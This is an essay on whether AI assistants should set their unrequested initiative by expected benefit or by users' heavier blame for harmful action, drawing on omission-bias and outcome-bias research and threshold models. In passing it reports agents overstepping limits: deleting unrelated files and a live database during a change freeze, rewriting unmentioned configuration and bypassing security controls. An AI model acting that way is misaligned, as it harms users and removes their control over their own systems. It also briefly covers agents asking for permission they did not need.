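# Should AI assistants set their initiative by users' blame or by expected benefit?

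## What are the two policies, and where do they disagree?

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks such as drafting text, writing code or managing a calendar. Many now work as agents that read files, run commands and change things on their own before reporting back. As they work, agents come across matters that the user never raised. An agent's initiative is whatever it does about these matters beyond its instructions. Designers have to decide how much initiative to build in. This is difficult partly because people may blame an assistant more for harm it causes by acting than for an equal loss it lets happen.

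Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix one bug, and the assistant finds a second, unmentioned bug that it could also fix. There is a 0.9 probability that the second fix is sound and saves the developer 60 minutes of later work, and a 0.1 probability that another part of the program relied on the apparent bug, so the developer loses 120 minutes tracing and undoing the change. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same situation, in which an agent repairing a parsing error finds and repairs a separate defect. The paper notes that the same correct repair can call for more or less autonomy, depending on how involved the user wants to be.

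### Levels of initiative

The assistant has several options. It can fix only the first bug and not mention the second. It can mention the second bug in its report. It can offer a specific fix and wait for a yes. It can make the fix in a form that the developer can easily undo, such as a separate saved change. Or it can do something irreversible, such as running the altered code on live records and overwriting them. The last two are unrequested actions, steps that the user neither asked for nor approved beforehand.

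Researchers divide this range in different ways. Oh and colleagues use three levels: prepare, suggest and execute. Preparing means gathering material without showing it or changing anything, so it looks like silence to the user until the assistant presents something. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios about when agents should ask, distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions. Given the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", an agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, which keeps it for 30 days, but the same instruction may not justify deleting it permanently.

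Silence is at one end of this scale and can be the right choice. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, would judge a coding agent partly by whether it stays silent when intervention is unwarranted. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe agents at the other end, which went beyond harmless requests by deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials or rewriting configuration that the user had never mentioned.

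### Acts, omissions and the blame weight

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people pairs of options, an act and an omission, with the same intentions and consequences. Participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, or as the less bad decision. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov discuss reports that people sometimes show the opposite preference, for action. In the bug case, a developer with omission bias would be angrier about losing two hours to a bad fix than about losing two hours to a bug that the assistant saw and left alone.

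Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decider could know at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) found that outcomes affected participants' ratings of decisions even when participants knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known. Developers may therefore call the same fix reckless in the unlucky tenth of cases and smart in the other nine tenths.

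These two biases can combine. The developer sees the damage when a fix goes wrong, but may never learn that the assistant spotted a bug and stayed silent, and so has no bad outcome to hold against it. People could therefore blame the assistant more for failed fixes than for silence even if they have no omission bias.

The blame weight, λ, measures the gap. It is how many times more a loss counts when the assistant causes it by acting than when the assistant lets it happen. At λ = 1, both losses count the same. At λ = 3, one minute lost to a bad fix counts as much as three minutes lost because the assistant said nothing.

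A high λ differs from general caution, as an example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows. Alice has $80 in the stock market. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment.

- An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.
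- A risk-averse assistant, which penalises variation in the return whatever its source, never makes the free $10 trade. It will shrink or cancel the investment instead.
- A harm-averse assistant penalises only losses that it causes, compared with leaving the investment alone. It never reduces Alice's expected return, and if the penalty is high enough it makes the $10 trade.

The blame weight works like the penalty in the third case. (Richens and colleagues use λ for the extra weight only, so a blame weight of 3 is a λ of 2.) The blame weight also requires a default to measure harm against. For the second bug, the default is doing only what the developer asked. If the developer had said "fix anything you find", leaving the bug alone would depart from the default.

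### The threshold rule

A benefit-calibrated policy is to act unasked whenever the expected benefit to the user exceeds the expected loss, counting both equally. A blame-calibrated policy is to act unasked only when the benefit outweighs the possible harm at the weight that users' blame gives it. Write p for the probability that the action helps, B for the benefit if it does and C for the loss if it does not. The blame-calibrated assistant acts if

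pB > (1 − p)λC

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > λC / (B + λC).

The benefit-calibrated policy is the same rule with λ set to 1. For the second bug, B is 60 minutes, C is 120 minutes and p is 0.9. The λ values of 3 and 6 below are illustrative, not measured.

| Blame weight λ | p must exceed | Weighted value of fixing the bug unasked | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 54 − 12 = +42 minutes | Fixes it |
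| 3 | 0.86 | 54 − 36 = +18 minutes | Fixes it |
| 6 | 0.92 | 54 − 72 = −18 minutes | Holds back |

The benefit-calibrated assistant fixes the bug and saves the developer 42 minutes on average. The blame-calibrated assistant also fixes it at λ = 3, but at λ = 6 it holds back and the developer goes without that saving. Success is nine times as likely as failure, and failure loses twice as much time as success saves, so the blame-calibrated assistant holds back only when λ is above 4.5. Showing that users blame action somewhat more than inaction therefore doesn't settle what the assistant should do here, because the decision depends on how much more they blame it.

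The rule is older than AI agents. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived thresholds for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In the simplest form of their model, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person. Replacing H with C gives the benefit-calibrated threshold. Horvitz applied the same reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His LookOut system read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and acted when that probability was high enough.

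Medicine also has a version of λ. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for how much a patient minds harm from the treatment, such as bleeding caused by a blood thinner, compared with harm from the disease. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) represents "do no harm" by assigning a larger loss to harming a patient by treatment than to failing to help one. Equal weights are a special case.

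Their mathematics also implies that the two policies require different information. With equal weights, a decision maker needs to know only the average effect of acting, but with unequal weights, they also need to know how often acting harms someone who would otherwise have been fine. Ordinary data cannot show this, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. The gamble on the second bug saves 42 minutes on average, and another fix might save exactly 42 minutes every time. A benefit-calibrated assistant treats the two alike, but at λ = 6 a blame-calibrated one takes the sure saving and refuses the gamble.

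### How much they disagree

The two policies disagree only when p falls between their thresholds, which are 0.67 and 0.92 for a bug with these stakes and λ = 6. Below that range both assistants leave the bug alone, and above it both fix it. If p were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the policies would agree about three times in four at λ = 6 and four times in five at λ = 3. Real cases may not be so evenly spread, though. A competent coding assistant may well meet many bugs where p is about 0.9, which is in the range of disagreement at λ = 6.

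The band where the two policies disagree is very narrow when the possible loss and gain differ greatly in size. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, as when an assistant could permanently delete files to save the user a little tidying, the thresholds are 0.990 and 0.998, and both assistants nearly always hold back. If the loss is a hundredth of the gain, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.06, and both nearly always act. The policies disagree mainly when the loss and gain are closer in size and the assistant is fairly sure, but not very sure, that it is right. Holding back loses the user the most at the top of the band. On the second bug, it forgoes 6 minutes on average at p = 0.7 and about 46 at p = 0.92.

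People seem to find it hard to judge whether an assistant should act without being asked. Pochampally had three computer-science students label pairs of scenarios that were identical except for whether the user had requested the action. The students voted to go ahead 80.6% of the time when the user had requested it and 52.8% of the time when the user had not. The sample is small, but these students treated unrequested action as a judgment call. The ten AI models in the same test came closer to ruling it out, and their rates of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user had not requested the action.

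### When asking settles the matter

Often the assistant can avoid the choice by mentioning the bug and asking before fixing it. Suppose a message takes 6 minutes of the developer's attention, and the developer can tell a sound fix from an unsound one. Asking is then worth 54 − 6 = 48 minutes on average, compared with 42 for acting unasked, so even the benefit-calibrated assistant should ask. It would act without asking only if p were above 0.95, and the blame-calibrated assistant at λ = 6 would do so only above 0.99. The range of p over which the two policies disagree shrinks from about 26 percentage points to about 4.

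Horvitz's model includes this option, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and a second between asking and acting. In Pauker and Kassirer's model, doctors likewise withhold treatment when the probability of disease is low, order a test when it is intermediate, and treat when it is high. The calculation depends on the developer giving a good answer. A developer who approves every suggestion without looking loses the same 120 minutes in the bad cases, even though the developer made the decision.

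The case for asking weakens as interruptions take up more of the developer's time. Once a message about the second bug would use up more than 12 minutes, the benefit-calibrated assistant does better to fix the bug without asking. The blame-calibrated assistant at λ = 6 keeps asking until the loss reaches 54 minutes, and past that point it says nothing. Few messages take 12 minutes to read, but breaking a developer's concentration at a bad moment might waste that much time. Lost time is also not the only drawback of asking. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports an experiment in which office workers imagining an AI tool found an unrequested offer of help about as threatening to their sense of competence as help the tool gave without asking.

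When a user is away and cannot answer, the assistant can often avoid the choice by preparing the fix and presenting it later. People seem to like this. In a study of 30 people by Oh and colleagues, participants accepted correct help that competed with their ongoing work only 26.7% of the time, but they accepted help prepared during their inactive hours 97.8% of the time, even when it needed correcting the next morning. The choice is harder when the fix cannot wait. If the program goes out to customers at six in the morning and the developer wakes at eight, asking is no different from staying silent, and the assistant has to act or let the bug through.

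### What the dispute turns on

All of this takes λ as given, but it is an empirical question whether users blame AI assistants more for acting than for holding back, and by how much. If λ is close to 1, the two policies are nearly the same.

Even if the gap is real and large, it might be a mistake. A developer who blames the bad fix more heavily may be overlooking that silence has downsides too. Or the developer may care about deciding what happens to their own code, apart from how many minutes each decision saves. The rule above leaves out this control interest because it counts only minutes. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues trusted an agent less when it acted without approval, even though its work was correct. However, the user in those scenarios had told the agent always to ask first, so the result is evidence about ignoring an instruction more than about initiative in general.

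An assistant also has to choose which of a user's judgments to follow. The same developer may be furious about the fix on the day and agree a week later, calm and fully informed, that it was a good bet. Following the later judgment means overriding what the user feels now for the user's own good, which comes close to paternalism. Users can settle some of this in advance, as when LookOut let them set its thresholds.

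Finally, the 0.9 is usually the assistant's own estimate. If the fixes it rates at 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the developer loses an average of 12 minutes on each unrequested fix the benefit-calibrated assistant makes. A blame weight of 6 would have prevented these fixes, even if users' blame were entirely mistaken.

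## Do users blame AI assistants more for acting than for holding back?

For the second bug, the two policies differ only if users weigh a loss from a bad fix more than 4.5 times as heavily as an equal loss from silence. It is hard to say whether they do, because most research on acts and omissions concerns how people judge other people.

### People judging people

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 results from 21 samples. On average, people judged harm done by acting more harshly than harm allowed by not acting. The effect size (g), which is the difference between the two average ratings divided by how much individual ratings vary, was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.45 means that someone judging the act will be harsher than someone judging the omission about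 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The gap was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, so a developer might blame an assistant for a risky fix that the developer would also have made. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, although the effect remained after most corrections for it. Yeung and colleagues had too few studies to determine what makes the gap larger or smaller, but they found some indication that the actor's responsibilities matter. This could be important for an assistant whose job is to look after someone's code.

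Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, recruited 313 American participants to repeat an experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant read only one version of each story, whereas participants in the original compared the act and the omission side by side. Reading one version is closer to how a user encounters a single failure.

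In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. In the other, a witness to a car accident either tells the police that the innocent driver caused it or tells them nothing. Participants rated the acts as more immoral than the omissions, with effect sizes of 0.45 and 0.47. These match the meta-analysis but are less than half the original effects, which Jamison and colleagues put at 1.21 and 1.46.

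The replication also shows how much an estimate of the blame weight, λ, could depend on the question asked. Where the harm occurred, participants rated recommending the dressing at 78 out of 100 for immorality and staying silent at 64. For the witness, they rated lying at 80 and silence at 73. The ratios of these scores would give a blame weight of about 1.2 for the dressing and 1.1 for the witness. Participants also said how much money the victim should receive. Jamison and colleagues averaged these awards as logarithms. Converted back to dollars, the typical awards were about $1,450 for recommending the dressing and $200 for silence, and about $2,570 for the witness's lie and $820 for silence. The ratios of these awards would give a blame weight of about 7 for the dressing and 3 for the witness.

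Neither pair of ratios is a good estimate of λ. The immorality scale stops at 100, which reduces the difference between the ratings of two bad deeds, and averaging logarithms lets people who award little or nothing greatly lower the typical award. Still, the same people judging the same deeds gave ratios both above and below 4.5.

The characters in these stories also want the harm to happen, whereas a coding assistant presumably doesn't want to break the program. Participants saw the harmful acts as more intentional than the omissions, with effect sizes of 0.28 and 0.58, which may partly explain why they judged the acts more harshly. If users assume that an assistant meant to help, the gap between acts and omissions could be smaller for AI.

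### Unrequested help that does no harm

People can dislike an assistant's initiative even when nothing goes wrong. Harari and Amir ran two experiments in which full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation. In the first, with 761 participants, either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor helped, with or without being asked. In the second, with 571 participants, an AI tool built into PowerPoint either responded to a request, offered help and waited for an answer, or announced that it had already drafted a presentation.

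Participants then rated how far the help threatened their sense of competence and how likely they were to use the technology in future.

| Helper and situation | Threat | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 80.5 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 72.5 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 57.2 |
| PowerPoint AI, asked | 2.47 | 58.7 |
| PowerPoint AI, offers unasked | 2.93 | 51.5 |
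| PowerPoint AI, delivers a draft unasked | 2.84 | 55.6 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help in both experiments. The increase was one point for a colleague but a third of a point for ChatGPT, partly because people found ChatGPT's help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had asked for it. In the second experiment, offering help and delivering it did not differ significantly in how threatening people found them (p = 0.518).

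The figures for future use are harder to interpret. Harari and Amir tested them only through threat, by estimating whether people who felt more threatened were also less inclined to use the tool, and by how much. In the first experiment, each extra point of threat was associated with about 6.5 points less future use. By that estimate, the extra threat from unrequested ChatGPT help explains about 2 of the 9 points by which future use fell. Something else about unrequested help may explain the rest, or some of the difference may be chance.

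The dislike looks like a reaction to the suggestion that one needs help. It can't be omission bias or outcome bias, because none of these stories shows the AI's help failing or the presentation suffering from its silence.

That kind of dislike enters the threshold rule in a different place from λ. Suppose that any unrequested help, good or bad, annoys the user by an amount worth k minutes. The assistant should then act if

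pB − (1 − p)λC > k.

The λ term applies only to failures, so it shrinks as the assistant becomes more accurate, but k stays the same however good the fixes are. With equal weights, fixing the second bug is still worthwhile unless the developer would give up more than 42 minutes to avoid the annoyance. If an offer is as threatening as finished work, offering the fix instead of making it doesn't reduce k.

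The last point may hold only for mild kinds of initiative. The PowerPoint tool delivered a draft that the worker could ignore, and it didn't overwrite anything. People might well see a larger difference between an offer and an action if the action changed their own slides.

### What users complain about

Complaints about agents are far more often about overreach than about holding back. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 reports of agents handling delegated work in ways that users had not expected. In 498 of these, the agent did things outside the task, and in 81 it asked for permission or input that it didn't need. In another 276, it took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without checking first.

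Complaint counts depend not only on how much users blame an agent each time, but also on how often something happens, how often users notice it and how many of them post about it. The ratio of 498 to 81 therefore does not establish a blame weight of about 6. If agents exceeded their task six times as often as they asked a needless question, users who minded both equally would produce about the same ratio.

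Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 regular users of agents to check how well complaints reflect experience. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of these users had experienced each one (ρ = 0.031).

Users in the survey also rated severity, which is closer to blame per event. Needless requests for permission averaged 1.93 on a five-point scale, among the mildest of the 23 kinds of failure. Users rated bypassing a security control (4.24) and exposing private information (4.14) as the most severe. But a needless question may waste a few seconds, while a bypassed control could expose a whole company, so users could give these ratings even with a λ of exactly 1.

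There is also no category for an agent that noticed a problem and kept quiet. The nearest is stopping before the task is finished, which accounts for 301 reports. Survey participants also rated it as fairly mild, at 2.35. But an agent that stops early fails to do what the user asked, and the user never mentioned the second bug.

Incident databases also miss cases where an agent should have acted but didn't. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public collections and included only cases where the agent had caused an actual failure or harm. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. An agent that could have prevented such a loss but said nothing would be unlikely to make the news.

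### Sharing the blame with the user

One reason to expect λ above 1 for an assistant is that it bears more of the blame when it acts without being asked. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who instructs an AI to make money. The AI does so by hacking bank accounts, which the user never suggested. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, where the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the AI's blame was 47 and the user's was 87.

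The AI did the same damage in both cases, which differed in who chose the method. By the same logic, a developer takes on some of the blame for a bad fix after saying "fix anything you find", but little after mentioning only the first bug. However, hacking a bank is a crime, unlike a well-meant repair. Carro and Lagnado also compared the AI with its user, not with an AI that did nothing, so we can't estimate λ from their numbers.

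Awad, Levine and colleagues came closer in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). Their participants read about cars with a main driver and a standby driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. In one story, the main driver is rightly keeping to the lane, and the standby driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver is heading for a pedestrian, and the standby driver fails to swerve. The researchers also tested cars with a single driver who makes the same mistakes. Ratings run from 0 to 100 and combine blame with causal responsibility.

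| Driver judged | Swerved wrongly | Failed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Machine on standby, human driving | 84 | 53 |
| Machine on standby, another machine driving | 81 | 69 |
| Machine driving alone | 81 | 76 |
| Human on standby, another human driving | 84 | 74 |

Participants were harsher on the swerve in every row, by 30 points when a machine backs up a human but only 5 when a machine drives alone. When the standby machine swerves wrongly, only the machine has made a mistake, but when it fails to swerve, the human has made one too, and participants moved blame from the machine to the human.

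The second bug resembles the top row. If the assistant leaves the bug alone, the developer can see that a person wrote it, but if the assistant's fix breaks something, there may be nobody else to blame. So people could blame an assistant much more for acting even if they cared little about the difference between acts and omissions itself.

The comparison with cars has limits. Every story ends in a death, so Awad and colleagues could not test whether a good outcome reduces blame. The standby machine was also supposed to intervene. If an assistant was told to fix only one bug, people might blame it more for intervening and less for staying silent.

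### Evidence against a large gap for machines

Several experiments, most of them using moral dilemmas, suggest that people distinguish less between acting and not acting when they judge a machine than when they judge a person. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 195 students about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Students blamed an AI program more than a railway worker (44 versus 32 out of 100), but they did not blame either significantly more or less for diverting the trolley than for leaving it on course.

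A second group of 194 students judged a version in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. They rated pushing as more wrong (65) than not pushing (39), and they made this distinction for both humans and AI. People therefore don't always judge an AI's omission the same way as its act, and the kind of act seems to matter.

Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier work on robots, with mixed results. In one set of studies, people blamed humans considerably more for sacrificing one person than for refraining, but blamed robots almost as much for refraining as for sacrificing. Another study found that neither the kind of agent nor the choice affected how wrong people thought the decision was. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a military example in which, as in the first set, the choice mattered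 less for artificial agents than for humans. People held a human drone pilot far more responsible for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents similarly for either choice.

The gap may reverse when robots give advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), robots that recommended inaction received an average blame rating of 5.26, compared with 4.16 for robots that recommended action, but the statistical evidence for that difference was inconclusive. If the difference is real, one explanation is that people expect a machine to work out and recommend the option that does the most good.

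Equal blame in a dilemma does not mean that λ is 1, though. Diverting the trolley kills one person and leaving it alone lets five die, so people who blame the AI equally for either choice may be giving the death it caused much more weight than each death it allowed. These studies are evidence against the rule that people always blame machines more for acting, but they don't show that people give the same weight to a loss an AI causes and an equal loss it allows.

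### Credit when things go well

A user who blames an assistant for one bad fix may also be grateful for nine good ones. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people gave an AI driving assistant more credit than blame. Their 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility with another car approaching. The assistant was either switched off or switched on and warning the driver by voice or by vibrating the wheel. The story ended with either a crash or a near miss.

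On a 200-point scale, participants rated the active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when the cars collided. The driver's own rating differed by only about 3 points. Participants also rated the active assistant more responsible than the inactive one, by 47 points when the cars collided and 137 points when they did not.

Credit for good fixes could offset some of a high blame weight. If users multiply the benefit of a good fix by μ and the loss from a bad one by λ, an assistant that follows their reactions acts when pμB > (1 − p)λC, so only the ratio λ/μ matters. With λ = 6 and μ = 2, the assistant would fix the second bug, just as it does at λ = 3. If μ is larger than λ, an assistant that follows users' reactions would be more willing to act than one that follows the benefit-calibrated policy.

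However, the driving study only weakly supports a large μ. The active assistant only gave a warning, which failed to prevent the accident in the crash version, so the study did not test an assistant whose own action does the damage. The inactive assistant could not have helped, so it was not holding back. Longin and colleagues also ran the crash and near-miss stories as separate stages with different participants, instead of randomly assigning people to an outcome.

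Outcome bias may work differently for machines. In another experiment, reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot slightly less when its decision led to harm than when no harm followed, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of two comparisons. Human agents tended to get more blame for worse outcomes. Longin and colleagues relay the possible explanation that people become stricter about who can count as a responsible agent once real harm has occurred. If so, a developer who loses two hours to a bad fix may blame the company that made the assistant, or their own decision to use it.

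### The missing experiment

To measure λ for an assistant, researchers would need to vary both what the assistant does and how things turn out. The bug case would need four stories: the assistant fixes the bug and the fix works, it fixes the bug and the developer loses 120 minutes, it leaves the bug and no harm follows, or it leaves the bug and the developer loses the same 120 minutes. Jamison and colleagues crossed acts and omissions with outcomes in this way, but their stories involved people who meant harm. A search found no study that used this design with an AI assistant, and none of the studies above gives a value for λ.

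Even the four stories would not be enough if participants only rated blame from 0 to 100, since a score of 80 need not mean twice as much blame as a score of 40. A better method would hold the loss from the bad fix at 120 minutes and increase the loss from silence until participants blame the assistant equally for both. If that happens at 360 minutes, λ is 3. Repeating this with other stakes would show whether λ stays the same, since users might weigh a lost afternoon and a deleted archive differently.

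People may also judge imagined failures more harshly than real ones. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who merely thought it plausible. One participant had thrown away all of an agent's changes and redone the fix by hand, yet rated the failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Experience may teach people how to recover, or people who mind failures strongly may stop using agents and never gain the experience.

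Researchers would also have to tell participants that the assistant saw the bug and left it. Real developers often won't know this and so won't blame the assistant for staying silent, in which case their reactions would imply an infinite λ.

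## When is harsher blame for acting a mistake?

The psychologists who first described omission bias and outcome bias regarded both as errors. If they were right, a high blame weight, λ, partly reflects users' mistakes, so an assistant has less reason to follow it.

### The case that omission bias is an error

Vaccination is the best-known example. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that flu was spreading and that their child's risk of dying from it was 10 in 10,000. A vaccine would protect the child from flu, but it would kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate.

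A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept any rate below 10. Baron and Ritov report in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994) that most people's limit was well under 9. The reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average, and some people would accept no risk from the vaccine.

These limits imply values of λ for the parents' own choices. A parent who stops at 5 counts one death from the vaccine as heavily as two from the flu, so λ is 2. A parent who accepts no risk has an infinite λ. With a λ of 2, an assistant would still fix the second bug.

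In a simpler test, Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate two options for a patient with an infection. In some versions, the chance of permanent brain damage was 20% with no treatment and 15% with treatment. Other versions swapped the figures. Each participant answered as a doctor, as a public health official and as the patient. Across all versions, they rated treatment 16 points lower than doing nothing, on a scale from −100 to 100. The gap was 14 points when they imagined being the patient.

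The patient's version is the clearest evidence of an error. The patient has no bad motive and puts nobody else at risk, and theories of rational choice agree that someone deciding for themselves should take the option with the better expected result. But the effect was modest. Participants rated the riskier option higher in 13% of comparisons when that option was inaction, and in 2% when it was treatment. Most people favoured the lower risk most of the time, and the gap in the patient's version only just reached statistical significance.

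Spranca and colleagues think people make this mistake by applying a good rule to cases it doesn't fit. It normally makes sense to blame people more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it, because those who act usually know what they are doing, while those who fail to prevent harm often haven't noticed the danger. Applying the rule when both people know the facts is like using the formula for the area of a parallelogram, base times height, on a trapezoid.

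Participants' explanations support this account. Many thought it mattered whether the harm would have happened if the actor had been absent. When one scenario varied only this, about half of 27 participants changed their ratings. People could easily reason the same way about an assistant, because the second bug would still be there if the developer had never opened the program. Spranca and colleagues reply that the actor in their stories was present and did know.

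### Doing harm and allowing it

Some philosophers, including Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn and Fiona Woollard, think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, people who judge harmful acts more harshly than omissions may be responding to a real moral difference.

Foot compared two drivers hurrying to save five people. One drives past a dying stranger who also needs help. The other runs over someone on the road because there is no other way to reach the five. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but most people think only the first driver acts rightly. Foot concluded that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help.

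Quinn defended this by arguing that if others could harm you whenever it did enough good, your body and your life would be a common resource and not really yours. Woollard similarly argues that something can belong to a person only if others are not free to impose on it.

Spranca and colleagues object that such views rest on intuitions about cases that often differ in other ways. For example, someone who refuses to shoot one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten may reasonably fear that agreeing would encourage more such threats. Philosophers can also have biases. These are fair points about Foot's drivers, but they don't address Quinn's and Woollard's explanations of why the distinction should matter.

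Their explanation fits the second bug less well. Foot's driver sacrifices one person to save others, whereas here the same developer will probably save an hour but might lose two to a bad fix. The assistant has the same goal as the developer and isn't using the developer for anyone else's benefit. Ritov and Baron's participants seem to have cared about this difference. According to Baron and Ritov, participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the children the vaccine would kill would have died of flu anyway.

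Part of the objection still holds. A surgeon who performs a helpful operation without asking has imposed on the patient even though nobody else gains, and a developer may feel the same about their code. But that complaint is about control, and it applies whether or not the fix works. A developer who is happy with the nine good fixes and outraged by the tenth is therefore objecting to something other than a loss of control. In the threshold rule, the complaint about control belongs with k, the fixed penalty for any unrequested help, not λ.

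The philosophers' reasons apply more fully when other people are involved. If the developer's program has customers, a fix could save the developer an hour but lose a customer's data. One person would then be harmed for another's benefit, as in Foot's example, and it would be reasonable to count the customer's loss more heavily because the assistant caused it.

### Doubts about the vaccination studies

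Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, disputed both the finding and the label. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults to decide about vaccination when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. In two further experiments, they found problems with the earlier measures that could have made people look more opposed to vaccines than they were.

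Jamison and colleagues say one problem is that asking for the highest acceptable death rate requires people to trade off probabilities, which is harder than choosing whether to vaccinate. People may also hold fixed beliefs about life and death and refuse any option that could kill a child, without comparing the risks. Someone might answer zero for this reason, and an infinite λ would then describe the answer poorly.

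Connolly and Reb found that people's intentions about vaccinating depended more on the regret they expected to feel if things went badly. Some expected to regret vaccinating and others expected to regret not vaccinating. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

Regret could justify giving failed fixes some extra weight. If a bad fix would ruin the developer's evening as well as waste two hours, the loss is more than 120 minutes. But this raises λ only if people regret bad actions more than bad inaction, and they don't always. In the stories about the tennis player and the car accident, Jamison and colleagues found slightly more regret for harmful inaction, with effect sizes of 0.19 and 0.26.

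What people consider normal may explain the difference. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) reviews evidence that people usually associate more regret with action than with inaction, but that this pattern weakens or even reverses when an earlier loss leads them to expect action. Users who come to expect initiative from an assistant might likewise start to blame it for silence.

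Connolly and Reb's criticism undermines only part of the case for omission bias. The effect also appears in the tennis and accident stories, which involve no probabilities or vaccines. But those stories concern how people judge someone who wants to do harm. There is much less evidence that the bias leads people to choose badly for themselves, which is closer to the developer's situation.

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

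The case against outcome bias is stronger, because many people who show it agree that they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. On average, students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

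The researchers then asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but the outcomes had affected the ratings of all four.

In a later experiment with 29 people, the analysis included decision ratings only from those who said outcomes should not count. They still showed the bias, though it averaged only 2.9 points on a 60-point scale. Some people who defended judging by outcomes thought good luck was a lasting quality of a doctor.

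Outcome bias can also lead people to trust the wrong decision maker. In another experiment, students imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 each if the card drawn was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the evenly split one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. The classmates who switched after losing had therefore made better decisions than those who switched after winning.

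The students judged them the opposite way. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. A developer who reacts this way could turn off an assistant that sensibly changes its approach after a bad fix, and keep one that has merely been lucky.

Outcome bias can count against inaction as well as action. When Baron and Hershey's participants judged gambles, they rated a decision lower if they knew that the rejected option would have paid more. A developer who learns that the assistant could have prevented a crash may likewise judge its silence more harshly.

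How harshly people judge an action may depend a great deal on what they know about the alternative. In one scenario from Ritov and Baron's *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (1995), a decision maker could change a production process or leave it alone. People rated changing it as better than leaving it when they did not know the outcome, but as worse once the decision maker learned that the option not chosen would have done even better. A developer usually knows how the alternative would have turned out when an assistant's fix fails, because the program was working that morning, but often doesn't when the assistant stays silent.

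### When a bad outcome is evidence

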